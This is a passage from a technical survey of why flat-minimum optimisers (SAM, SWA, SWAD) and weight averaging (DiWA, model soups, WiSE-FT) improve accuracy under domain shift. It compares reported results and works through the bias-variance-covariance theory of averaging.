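SAM also seems to help more on familiar domains. In the separate PACS experiment with held-out source pictures, it improved source accuracy more than SWA did, from 96.6% to 97.4%, but improved accuracy on the unseen domain less.

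SAM looks better in the experiments of Schapiro and Zhao, who trained small networks from scratch and compared SAM with Adam, a standard optimiser. They used four shifts: digits rotated by 60 degrees, digits with every pixel value raised, forest data sorted by distance from water, and school portraits sorted by year. Mean accuracy on the target rose from 66.6% to 70.0%, a gain of 3.4 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 4.76% is a relative gain. About two thirds of the 3.4-point gain comes from the digits with raised pixel values, where accuracy rose by 8.9 points. On the other three shifts it rose by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

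The comparison does not isolate the effect of SAM, because SAM's learning rate was ten times Adam's. One variant makes the uphill move only in the normalisation layers' weights, a small part of the network, and averaged 70.1%. This complicates the flatness explanation, because protecting the network against changes in most of its weights does not seem to have been necessary.

### Equal flatness, different accuracy

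On PACS, SAM's solutions were less flat than SWAD's, which fits the flatness explanation for SAM's smaller gain on DomainBed. Cha and colleagues measured flatness by moving the weights in random directions. SAM and SWA were flatter than ERM on average, and SWAD was the flattest in every comparison, on both the source domains and the unseen one. SWAD was also the most accurate, so flatness could explain its lead on PACS.

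Ramé and colleagues found a case in which flatness did not predict accuracy on an unseen domain. They trained on OfficeHome's clip art, product pictures and photos, tested on its art domain, and measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian. SAM and a moving average of the weights had similar traces on both the source domains and art, but the moving average was more accurate on art. Combining them gave a flatter solution than either method alone, but was less accurate than the moving average alone.

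They also averaged the final weights of separate runs, with and without SAM in each run. These are the accuracies on the art domain:

| Number of runs averaged | Ordinary runs | SAM runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| 20 | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| 60 | 67.7% | 67.4% |

The two columns differ little, and the 0.6-point gain for a single model is well within the variation between runs. Averaging 20 ordinary runs gained 4.4 points, and flattening the individual runs with SAM added nothing to that. The flatness measurements cover the moving average but not these averages of separate runs, so the table alone shows only that SAM did not help. The direct evidence against flatness as a predictor of accuracy is that the moving average was as flat as the SAM model but more accurate.

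Cha and colleagues found averaging flatter than SAM, whereas Ramé and colleagues found the two about equal. These measurements do not conflict. They come from different datasets and different kinds of average. The two measures themselves are closely related. If a network with $d$ weights is at a minimum, moving it a small distance $\gamma$ in a random direction raises the loss on average by

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

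so over short distances both measures rank models in the same order. They can disagree over longer distances, where the loss no longer looks like a parabola.

Someone who favours the flatness explanation could object that the trace makes SAM's solution look flatter than it really is. In the two-weight example, SAM lowers the trace from about 100 towards 2, yet $(10,0.1)$ and $(1,1)$ make identical predictions. If SAM has a similar effect in a ResNet-50, its solution could match the moving average's trace without being equally robust. This objection has some force, but it also means that a raw trace cannot support the claim that averaging works through flatness. The result also comes from a single target domain, so it gives little idea of how often equally flat models differ in accuracy.

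### SAM and SWA on ordinary test data

Measures of flatness differ more in how they rank models when one of them depends only on the steepest direction. A model with curvatures of 10 and 0.4 has a trace of 10.4, so by trace it is flatter than a model with curvatures of 6 and 6, which has a trace of 12. By largest curvature it is sharper, because 10 is greater than 6.

In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) measured flatness by the largest curvature. They compared ordinary training, SWA, SAM, and averaging the weights from a SAM run. Their 42 tasks covered images, language and graphs (data about linked items). They left out domain generalisation, which Cha and colleagues had already covered, so their results are not evidence about unseen domains. They measured both curvature and performance on two of the tasks, CIFAR-100 and Code2. In Code2, a network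 summarises Python code and is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Training | CIFAR-100, largest curvature | CIFAR-100, accuracy | Code2, largest curvature | Code2, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 673 | 80.93% | 16.7 | 15.73 |
| SWA | 265 | 82.55% | 16.8 | 16.56 |
| SAM | 237 | 82.75% | 11.3 | 16.30 |
| SAM with averaging | 117 | 83.17% | 10.0 | 16.83 |

The methods rank in the same order by flatness and accuracy on CIFAR-100, but not on Code2. There, SWA's solution was no flatter than that of ordinary training, yet SWA improved the score more than SAM did, even though SAM lowered the largest curvature by a third. Averaging can evidently help without reducing the largest curvature, even on ordinary test data.

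SAM also reached a different solution from ordinary training, besides changing the curvature, so a gain from SAM could come from that difference rather than from flatness. On both tasks, a ridge of high loss separated the two solutions, while SWA stayed in the same basin as ordinary training. On Code2, SAM ended at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

Among the other tasks, SWA and SAM often helped on different ones. SWA beat ordinary training in 10 of 12 graph experiments, and SAM did so in 4. On language tasks, SAM was best in 7 of 10, and SWA in none. This pattern is hard to explain if both methods work only by finding flat minima.

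Kaddour and colleagues report that combining SAM with weight averaging beat the worse of the two separate methods in 39 of 42 cases, but beat both in only about half. The combination did best on CIFAR-100 and Code2, while on DomainBed it did worse than averaging alone. The change of domain may explain this difference, but the experiments also used different networks and pretraining.

### Ranking many models by flatness

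If flatness predicts accuracy, it should also do so across large collections of models. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this with a measure that rescaling cannot change. Adaptive sharpness allows each weight to move by an amount proportional to its own size:

$$S(w)=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\rho|w_i|}\ L(w+\delta)-L(w).$$

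In the two-weight network with $\rho=0.1$, each weight can change by up to 10%. The worst loss is then 0.022 at both $(10,0.1)$ and $(1,1)$, as it should be, since both pairs of weights give the same function.

Andriushchenko and colleagues always measured sharpness on training data, then compared it with error on ordinary and shifted tests. They found that sharpness did not track error across all the models, and that even the flattest models did not reliably have low error.

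| Models | Shifted tests | Relation between flatness and accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | art, sketches, hard photographs | none, or flatter models were worse |
| 72 CLIP models, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | art, sketches, hard photographs | flatter models were consistently worse |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | sentence pairs that defeat simple shortcuts | almost none |
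| 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | noise, blur and other corruptions | no clear trend |

Wortsman and colleagues used these CLIP models for their model soups. The learning rate explains much of the reversal. Higher rates led to flatter solutions but also moved the network further from its pretrained features, which work well on art and sketches. Choosing the flattest of these models would therefore be a bad way to prepare for an unseen domain, but flattening a given model would not necessarily harm it.

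This problem doesn't arise with the BERT models, because they differed only in their random seeds. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but on one part of the shifted test their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. That wide range made this a good test of whether flatness protects a model against misleading cues. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

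The CIFAR-10 results may explain why smaller studies had found a connection. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had lower error on ordinary test images. This relation did not hold when Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled networks trained with different augmentation, where the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they first normalised the networks' outputs. In the vision transformers, flatness predicted error poorly even among those trained with the same augmentation.

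They also used a simple linear model to show that no single measure of flatness can be right for all data. With suitable scaling, the model's average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of those values. Coefficients of $(1,0,0,0)$ give an average-case sharpness of 1 and a worst-case sharpness of 1, while coefficients of $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ give 2 and 0.5. The model with one large coefficient is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, which suits data in which a single feature matters, but the model with equal coefficients is flatter by the worst-case measure.

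*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) later looked for a more useful signal in the sharpness of individual layers. It took nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and moved the weights of each in a straight line back towards their pretrained values. This interpolation improved some models and failed for others, and the models it failed for had at least one layer with almost no sharpness. Sharpness over the whole network again failed to predict accuracy on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, where flatter models did worse.

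Successful models also had such a layer, but it appeared at the point on the line where accuracy peaked. Setting half of the weights in these layers to zero before interpolating prevented a collapse in the two models tested. The layer-by-layer analysis covers only a few models and measures sharpness on labelled images from the shifted dataset, which someone preparing for an unseen domain would not have.

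### Changing flatness on purpose

Comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of flatness from that of the learning rate, or of anything else that affects both flatness and accuracy. Experiments that change flatness directly come closer to a causal test. Several recent ones use grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new examples right. They all test on ordinary held-out data, so they provide only indirect evidence about unseen domains.

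In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) pushed networks away from flat solutions during training. These networks took longer to generalise, even on datasets where grokking does not normally occur. Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness, which multiplies curvature by the size of the weights, may be necessary for generalisation.

The penalty in that experiment may not have targeted flatness alone. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that Han and colleagues used an upper bound that is easier to compute than relative flatness itself. For a single example it is

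$$B=\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\bigl(1-\|p\|^2\bigr),$$

where $W$ contains the weights of the last layer, $h$ the features and $p$ the predicted probabilities. Adding the same number to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can change $\|W\|^2$ a great deal. With two classes and one feature equal to 1, the weights $(1,-1)$ and $(11,9)$ give identical predictions. $B$ is 101 times larger for the second pair, although the exact relative flatness is the same.

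Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions but a hundredfold difference in $B$, then trained each network for one step with the penalty. The predictions diverged in every pair. In five image classifiers, the predicted probability of some class differed by at least 0.99. When Opazo removed the part of the weights that all classes share, the predictions no longer diverged.

The hundredfold gap was deliberate, but in ordinary image classifiers $B$ started only 10% to 12% above its corrected value. In long CIFAR-10 runs, the original penalty still lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, and accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the penalty. However, the networks in these runs did not consistently memorise on time and generalise late, the pattern that would support Han and colleagues. It remains an open question whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

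Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested the opposite intervention, making solutions flatter. Small transformers were trained to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. Runs used SAM, weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights), both or neither. SAM alone produced by far the flattest solutions, but none of its 180 runs, across nine SAM radii, generalised. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised, although their final solutions were much sharper.

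This is strong evidence that flatness is not sufficient, at least on this task, but weaker evidence that it is not necessary. Harwani relies mainly on the largest curvature and acknowledges that the results do not necessarily contradict those of Han and colleagues, who used a different measure.

Flatness was still relevant. SAM combined with weight decay reached the generalising solution in as little as a quarter of the epochs that weight decay alone needed. Each SAM update takes two gradients, so the saving in computation is closer to half. The benefit grew with the radius until SAM's linear approximation apparently became too inaccurate. SAM also sped up learning on standard image and text datasets, but those experiments do not separate its effect from the other causes of generalisation.

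Harwani explains the speed-up with a two-layer network that can either memorise examples one by one or learn the underlying rule. Both solutions have the same Hessian trace, so flatness cannot choose between them. With enough training examples the rule needs smaller weights overall, so weight decay favours it. SAM affects how long training stays at the memorising solution. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ stays near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$ if $\eta\lambda<2$. For SAM the condition is approximately

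$$\eta\lambda(1+c\lambda)<2,$$

where $c$ grows with the radius. With $\eta=0.1$ and $c=0.05$, gradient descent can remain at any minimum with a curvature below 20, but SAM leaves those with a curvature above about 12.4. If weight decay brings the memorising solution into that range, SAM escapes from it sooner. The proof covers only this small network with a squared loss, and it does not establish the same thresholds for transformers or for image classifiers.

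## Weight averaging as a way to cancel disagreement between models

Two classifiers trained on the same photographs and clip art often make different mistakes on sketches. Averaging their weights can cancel the mistakes they do not share, even if it does not change the flatness of the loss. Ramé and colleagues used this idea to explain why weight averaging helps on unseen domains. This explanation also fits SAM's weaker results there, since SAM trains a single model and so does not combine models with different mistakes.

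### From averaged weights to averaged predictions

An ensemble cancels mistakes because it averages the predictions themselves. A weight average does approximately the same when the weights are close together. Let $\theta_{\mathrm{WA}}$ be the mean of $M$ sets of weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$, and let $\Delta_m=\theta_m-\theta_{\mathrm{WA}}$ be the distance and direction of model $m$ from that mean. A first-order expansion of each model's prediction around the mean gives

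$$f(x,\theta_m)=f(x,\theta_{\mathrm{WA}})+\nabla f(x,\theta_{\mathrm{WA}})^\top\Delta_m+O(\|\Delta_m\|^2).$$

Averaging these $M$ equations puts the ensemble's prediction on the left. On the right, the gradient terms add up to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. What remains is

$$f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)=f(x,\theta_{\mathrm{WA}})+O(\Delta^2),\qquad \Delta=\max_m\|\Delta_m\| .$$

In the toy model that outputs $w^2$, the copies with weights 1.9 and 2.1 have linear terms of −0.4 and +0.4, which cancel. The remaining squared deviations, 0.01 for each copy, average to the 0.01 gap between the ensemble and the averaged model.

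### The four terms of the error

Suppose the model outputs one number and the loss is the squared error. Training involves chance, in the order of the batches for example, so imagine repeating it many times and let $\bar f(x)$ be the mean prediction over all those runs. Three quantities describe the models' errors on a picture $x$ with label $y$:

- The bias, $y-\bar f(x)$, is the error that remains in the mean prediction.
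- The variance, $\mathrm{var}(x)$, is the mean squared difference between one model's prediction and $\bar f(x)$.
- The covariance, $\mathrm{cov}(x)$, is the mean product of two models' differences from $\bar f(x)$. It is high when the models err in the same direction on the same pictures.

Write $e_m$ for model $m$'s difference from $\bar f(x)$. The ensemble's difference is then $\frac1M\sum_m e_m$. Its square contains $M$ terms of the form $e_m^2$, each with mean $\mathrm{var}(x)$, and $M(M-1)$ products of two different models' terms, each with mean $\mathrm{cov}(x)$. Dividing by $M^2$, adding the squared bias and switching from the ensemble to the weight average gives the decomposition of Ramé and colleagues:

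$$\mathbb E\,[\text{error}]=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim T}\Big[\mathrm{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\mathrm{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\mathrm{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The last term, called locality, depends on the expected squared distance $\bar\Delta^2$ between the individual weights and their mean. The table omits it and shows how much the other three terms matter.

| Case | bias² | Variance | Covariance | Error of one model | Error of an average of 20 |
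|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from varied runs | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.0735 |
| Similar checkpoints | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.121 |
| Models misled by the same cue | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.6105 |

Averaging removes nearly half of the error when the runs are varied, about a seventh when the checkpoints are similar, and under 2% when all the models share the same large bias. Averaging more models would reduce the error only slightly further. With 60 varied runs the error is 0.071, and no number of them can bring it below 0.07, the sum of the squared bias and the covariance.

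The improvement over a single model is $\frac{M-1}{M}(\mathrm{var}-\mathrm{cov})$. Covariance cannot exceed variance, so if the distance term is negligible, the average's expected error is no higher than that of a randomly chosen member, though it can still be higher than the best member's.

Accuracy does not always improve when squared error falls. Suppose three models vote between two classes, and each is right or wrong independently of the others. The majority is right about 65% of the time if each model is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Combining models can therefore lower accuracy on pictures that most of them get wrong.

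The derivation also assumes that all the models come from the same random process. This assumption suits independent runs, but checkpoints from one run differ systematically because later ones have trained for longer. Ramé and colleagues address this by shuffling the checkpoints, so that each becomes a random draw from the same set. Shuffling does not change the average, but bias and variance now describe a randomly picked checkpoint instead of a fully trained model.

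### Correlation shift and bias

To connect bias with the type of shift, Ramé and colleagues assume that the mean prediction $\bar f$ is nearly correct on the source domains. This is reasonable for a large network that has enough training data. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the functions that give the correct label in the source and the target. The squared bias on the target is then approximately

$$\int_{\text{shared}}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx+\int_{\text{target only}}(f_T-\bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx ,$$

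where "shared" means inputs that can occur in both domains.

The integral over shared inputs measures correlation shift, which can be large, as in Colored MNIST. One colour there has a mean label of 0.85 in the pooled sources and 0.10 in the target, so a model that uses only colour has a squared bias of $0.75^2$, or about 0.56. All the runs learn the same colour rule and averaging preserves it, so weight averaging does not solve the problem, as later tests on that dataset confirmed.

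Diversity shift can raise variance, but the decomposition does not guarantee that it leaves bias unchanged. Inputs with features that only the target has count as diversity shift, yet they fall into the integral over target-only inputs, called support mismatch, which is part of the bias term. If no source domain contains sketches, every run might mistake the same sketched horse for a dog, and that shared error would be bias. Ramé and colleagues suggest that pretraining can reduce the mismatch by mapping source and target pictures to overlapping features.

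### Diversity shift and variance

The argument that diversity shift raises variance relies on stronger assumptions. Ramé and colleagues treat the network as a kernel method, which is accurate for extremely wide networks whose features hardly change during training. The kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how strongly training on one picture affects the prediction for another. They also assume that every training picture has the same value $K(x_S,x_S)=\lambda_S$ and that different training pictures barely interact, so that $K$ is close to zero for any two of them. The variance on a new picture is then approximately

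$$\mathrm{var}(x)\approx K(x,x)-\frac{1}{\lambda_S}\sum_{x_S}K(x,x_S)^2 .$$

Suppose $K(x,x)=\lambda_S=1$. A new photograph with a similarity of 0.5 to three training pictures, and none to the rest, has a variance of $1-3\times0.25=0.25$. A sketch with a similarity of only 0.1 to three training pictures has a variance of 0.97. The training data barely constrain the models' predictions for the sketch, so the models can disagree about it.

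Averaged over a whole target dataset, the formula becomes

$$\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(X_S,X_T)+\lambda_T-\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\beta_T ,$$

where $n_S$ is the number of training pictures and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between the source and target pictures. The other two terms depend on how similar the target pictures are to themselves ($\lambda_T$) and to each other ($\beta_T$). For a fixed target, variance therefore falls as the source pictures move closer to it. The formula does not show that sketches must have a higher variance than photographs as targets, because changing the target changes all three terms.

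These assumptions fit fine-tuned networks only loosely. A pretrained network gives two photographs of horses similar features, so the two interact. Ramé and colleagues cite evidence that training pictures interact weakly at the start of training but form blocks of similar pictures by the end. They sketch an extension that keeps one picture from each block, which would give an upper limit on the variance, but leave the full proof to later work.

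The kernel assumption makes a model's outputs linear in its weights, so weight averages and ensembles should agree if it holds. On OfficeHome, they came close to agreeing under mild training settings but not under extreme ones. The assumption is therefore tolerable for gentle fine-tuning but fails badly for aggressive fine-tuning.

The variance formula, which comes from the theory of Gaussian processes, also assumes that models differ because their starting functions were drawn at random, but the models in a weight average share a starting point. If a network were exactly linear in its weights, plain gradient descent from one start would reach the same solution regardless of the order of the batches. The formula is better read as a measure of how weakly the training data constrain a prediction than as a forecast of how much fine-tuning runs will differ.

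Measurements of disagreement offer more direct support. In *Model Ratatouille*, Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) trained models on three OfficeHome domains and found that the models disagreed less on held-out pictures from those domains than on art. Averaging also helped less on the familiar domains, as the theory predicts. However, the moving average of Arpit and colleagues helped more on familiar OfficeHome domains than on unseen ones.

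Variance can evidently be large even without a change of domain, particularly when training data are scarce. Falk and colleagues saw a related pattern in vision transformers tested on ordinary data, where averaging checkpoints from several epochs generally raised accuracy and seemed to help most when the gap between training and test performance was large.

### DiWA

If variance and bias depend mostly on the shift, covariance is the term researchers can most easily change. Checkpoints from one run share their settings, data order and augmentation, so their errors are highly correlated. Ramé and colleagues' Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA) instead averages models from independent runs. It closely resembles model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues developed at about the same time.

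DiWA uses the 20 runs that a DomainBed search over settings already requires. All start from the same ImageNet weights and the same classifier, but they differ in data order, learning rate, dropout (randomly switching off features during training) and weight decay. The settings vary only within a narrow range, with learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, so that averaging the runs' weights still works. DiWA takes the checkpoint with the best source validation accuracy from each run, then averages either all 20 or a greedily chosen subset.

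#### Evidence that disagreement matters

Ramé and colleagues tested the theory on the art domain of OfficeHome with groups of two to nine models. Each weight average was about as accurate as the ensemble of the same models, and usually slightly more accurate, so the first-order approximation works well for these models.

They measured the disagreement between two models by dividing the number of pictures that only one gets wrong by the number that both get wrong. If 30 pictures are misclassified by only one model and 60 by both, the ratio is 0.5. The more the models disagreed, the more the accuracy of their weight average exceeded their mean individual accuracy. This relationship became steeper as they averaged more models, as expected from the factor $(M-1)/M$ on the covariance. They found the same on the art domain of PACS, and with a measure that compares the models' features instead of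 their mistakes.

These results concern the gain over the members' mean accuracy, and badly trained models can also disagree a lot. Diversity therefore helps only if it does not lower the members' individual accuracy too much.

Ramé and colleagues also compared 60 models from separate runs with 60 checkpoints from one successful run. They ranked the models in each group by validation accuracy and averaged the best $M$. The two averages started at about the same accuracy and both improved as $M$ grew, but the average of separate runs improved more. Models from separate runs disagreed more than checkpoints from the same run, and varying the settings, the training data or the training objective increased the disagreement further.

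Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, derive a formula that explains why extra checkpoints cannot replace extra runs. They split the variance into fluctuation within a run, $V_{\mathrm{intra}}$, and persistent differences between runs, $V_{\mathrm{inter}}$. If the loss is quadratic near a minimum, averaging checkpoints from $N$ independent runs gives an excess loss of

$$B+\frac{V_{\mathrm{intra}}}{N K_{\mathrm{eff}}}+\frac{V_{\mathrm{inter}}}{N},$$

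where $B$ is the bias and $K_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective number of independent checkpoints per run. Suppose $V_{\mathrm{intra}}=0.06$ and $V_{\mathrm{inter}}=0.04$. Six effective checkpoints from one run leave a variance of $0.01+0.04=0.05$, while three from each of two runs leave $0.01+0.02=0.03$. Averaging within a run never reduces the difference between that run and the others.

#### Results on DomainBed

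DiWA averaged 67.6% accuracy over the five real DomainBed datasets with 20 models and 68.0% with 60, against 66.9% for SWAD. These scores used a ResNet-50 and source-domain validation. DiWA's runs also used linear probing, which trains the classifier on frozen pretrained features before fine-tuning the whole network, whereas SWAD started from a random classifier. The table separates the effect of linear probing from that of the averaging method.

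| Method | Random classifier | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, best of 20 runs | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Moving average within one run, best of 20 runs | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 models | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| DiWA, greedy choice from 20 models | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| DiWA, all 20 models | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| DiWA, 60 models | 67.1% | 68.0% |

With a randomly initialised classifier, DiWA's 20-model average scores 0.1 points below SWAD and its 60-model average scores 0.2 points above. Most of DiWA's reported lead over SWAD therefore comes from linear probing. The 60 models also have a data advantage, because they come from three random splits that each hold out a fifth of the source images, so together they train on about 99% of them.

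The moving average along a single run is a fairer comparison for DiWA, because its best run is chosen from the same number of runs. DiWA's average of 20 separate models beats the moving average by 0.2 points when the classifier is initialised randomly and by 0.5 points when it is initialised by linear probing. With linear probing, DiWA leads by 0.9 points on PACS, 0.8 on DomainNet and 0.6 on OfficeHome, but has no advantage on VLCS or TerraIncognita. The moving average alone achieves three quarters of DiWA's 2.0-point gain over ERM.

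Uniform averaging is also sensitive to bad runs. On TerraIncognita with a randomly initialised classifier, the average of all 20 models scored 48.9%, compared with 50.5% for the greedy selection and 49.9% for the moving average. The method does not need all 20 runs, since an average of only five models reached 67.1% with linear probing.

### Gaps in the theory

For an ensemble, the bias, variance and covariance terms describe the squared error exactly, so if a weight average does better than the ensemble, the difference must come from the distance term. The theory gives only that term's order of magnitude. On OfficeHome's art domain, the ensemble of 20 models gained 3.2 points over an ordinary model and the weight average gained 4.4. Cancelled disagreement can account for the first 3.2 points, but not for the other 1.2, which are more than a quarter of the gain.

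For the difference between weight averaging and ensembling, Ramé and colleagues refer to an approximation by Wortsman and colleagues, which relates it to the curvature of the loss between the models and to the models' confidence. They leave a complete analysis to future work. Weight averaging does not always beat ensembling. In average DomainBed accuracy, DiWA with 20 models is 0.4 points above the ensemble when the classifier is initialised by linear probing, but 0.3 points below it when the classifier is initialised randomly.

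The distance term reflects the expansion's requirement that the weights be close together, but in practice DiWA requires only that the loss stay low on the lines between them. This looser condition allows more varied models, but it doesn't guarantee that the averaged network will behave like an ensemble. When that approximation fails, as it does for models that start from different pretrained weights, variance reduction doesn't help.

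Ramé and colleagues measured disagreement and accuracy on the benchmarks, but did not measure bias, variance and covariance separately. Their results are consistent with the theory but don't test its individual terms, so the evidence that variance is the largest part of the error under diversity shift is indirect.

The explanations based on cancelled variance and flatness partly overlap. In the quadratic model of Huang and colleagues, variation in the weights adds $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta))$ to the loss, where $H$ is the Hessian of the test loss and $\mathrm{Cov}(\theta)$ describes how the weights vary between runs. This term shrinks when averaging reduces the covariance or when a flat minimum makes $H$ smaller. For a single weight with a variance of 0.02, a curvature of 10 adds 0.1 to the loss and a curvature of 1 adds 0.01, so averaging can remove ten times as much loss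 at the sharper minimum. This may be one reason why the gains from SAM and averaging are not additive on unseen domains.

Reduced disagreement between models may be another factor. Ramé and colleagues found that checkpoints from a SAM run made mistakes that were more alike than those of checkpoints from an ordinary run. *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff* (2024) later analysed ensembles trained with SAM and showed theoretically that lower sharpness came with lower diversity. Training each model on a different subset of the data improved the trade-off.

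### Making the models more diverse

If averaging benefits from disagreement between models, increasing that disagreement should help, as long as the models stay accurate and their weights can still be averaged. Ramé and colleagues tested this by averaging models trained with different objectives. On OfficeHome's art domain, averaging the weights of 20 models trained with ERM gave 67.3% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for 20 trained with Mixup and 67.7% for 20 trained with CORAL. An average that mixed all three kinds scored 68.4%, beating each single objective by little more than the variation between data splits.

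*Model Ratatouille* varies the starting points of the runs it averages. For an OfficeHome target, four of the 20 runs start from ImageNet weights. The other 16 are first fine-tuned on PACS, VLCS, TerraIncognita or DomainNet, four on each, and then on OfficeHome. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues obtained a DomainBed average of 68.1% with 20 models and 68.3% with 60, gains of 0.5 and 0.3 points over DiWA with the same number of models.

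Part of this gain may come from the additional data. DomainNet contains sketches, so a model trained on it has already seen sketches before it is tested on the ones in PACS. The extra training alone raised a single model's PACS accuracy from 85.9% to 89.0%, and averaging 20 such models raised it only to 89.5%. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues separated the effects better on OfficeHome's art domain, where they varied the share of models with extra DomainNet training. The average did best when about half the models had it. If only the additional data mattered, the average would have done best when all of them had it.

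The extra variety sometimes broke the connectivity between models. When one model started from weights trained on RxRx, a set of microscope images of cells, averaging failed on TerraIncognita and on a set of tissue slides but still worked on OfficeHome. The paper suggests that either the extra task or the final one has to resemble ImageNet closely enough to keep the models in the same low-loss region.

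Penalising similarity directly has been less successful. Xu (2023), in *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation*, trained models in pairs and penalised each pair when their gradients pointed in similar directions. Averaging the weights of 40 such models gave 88.5% on PACS, and averaging 30 gave 77.9% on VLCS. DiWA reached 88.7% and 78.4% with 20 ordinary models. On CIFAR-100, where the domain does not change, the penalty made no difference to the averaged model when the optimiser was Adam. Training models to have different gradients evidently does not guarantee that their mistakes will differ in a useful way.

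In *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, Chung, An and colleagues (2026) started with a model that locates cars, pedestrians and other objects from a vehicle's cameras. They made three copies and, to make them differ, set a random selection of weights in each to zero, chosen from the smallest 20% in every layer. They then fine-tuned the copies, letting the zeroed weights change again, and averaged the copies' weights.

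They compared this with a plain soup of three models that differed in learning rate. The score combines detection accuracy with errors in position, size and orientation, and runs from 0 to 1. For the smaller of two networks, it rose from 0.412 to 0.417 on clean pictures and from 0.324 to 0.333 on pictures with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The larger network gained 0.003 on clean pictures and 0.008 on corrupted ones. This fits the variance theory, which predicts bigger gains under diversity shift, though all these gains are small. The paper's headline improvement of 33.8% is for the most severe noise, where the score rose from 0.077 to 0.103.

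On clean pictures, deleting weights chosen from the smallest 20% gave the best score, 0.417, compared with 0.414 for the smallest 10% and 0.413 for the smallest 30%. A single damaged and retrained model scored only 0.412, so most of the benefit came from averaging. In the larger network, the deletions increased the distance between models fourfold, and the average still improved. Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to whether weights can be averaged. Chung and colleagues measured diversity in the weights but did not check whether the models' mistakes had become less correlated.

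Huang and colleagues studied weight averaging in language models during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and instruction tuning. They started several runs from one checkpoint and deliberately varied the data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimiser. Pairs of runs that had moved in less similar directions gained more from averaging, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.80. The best score rose from 68.79 with two runs to 69.08 with five, and each added run helped less than the one before. The decomposition predicts this pattern when models share some of their error.

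Averaging across separate runs requires more training, and with the same total training its advantage was slight. An average of checkpoints from one long run scored 68.55. When the same training was split over several runs, averaging only their final checkpoints scored 68.43, while averaging the best checkpoints from each run scored 68.72. These scores are from standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, so they support the idea that averaging cancels variance but don't show how this works on an unseen domain.

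*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) extends the four-term decomposition to Mixout, which trains only one model and randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during fine-tuning.

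## Explanations from features, pretraining and checkpoint choice

Cancelled disagreement cannot explain why a weight average sometimes beats an ensemble of the same models, as it did by 1.2 points on OfficeHome's art domain. The theory also assumes that all the models come from the same random process, but some successful averages combine two very different models. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and several of the same colleagues developed before model soups, averages a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

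$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{fine}} .$$

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2024) examined WiSE-FT with a CLIP network fine-tuned on ImageNet. CLIP can classify pictures by matching them to class names, without fine-tuning.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
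|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 49.8% | 48.2% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 36.7% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 57.3% | 63.0% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points and lowered mean accuracy under shift by 4.3 points. The average of the models before and after fine-tuning beat both of them on every test set.

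### Misleading cues that dilute each other

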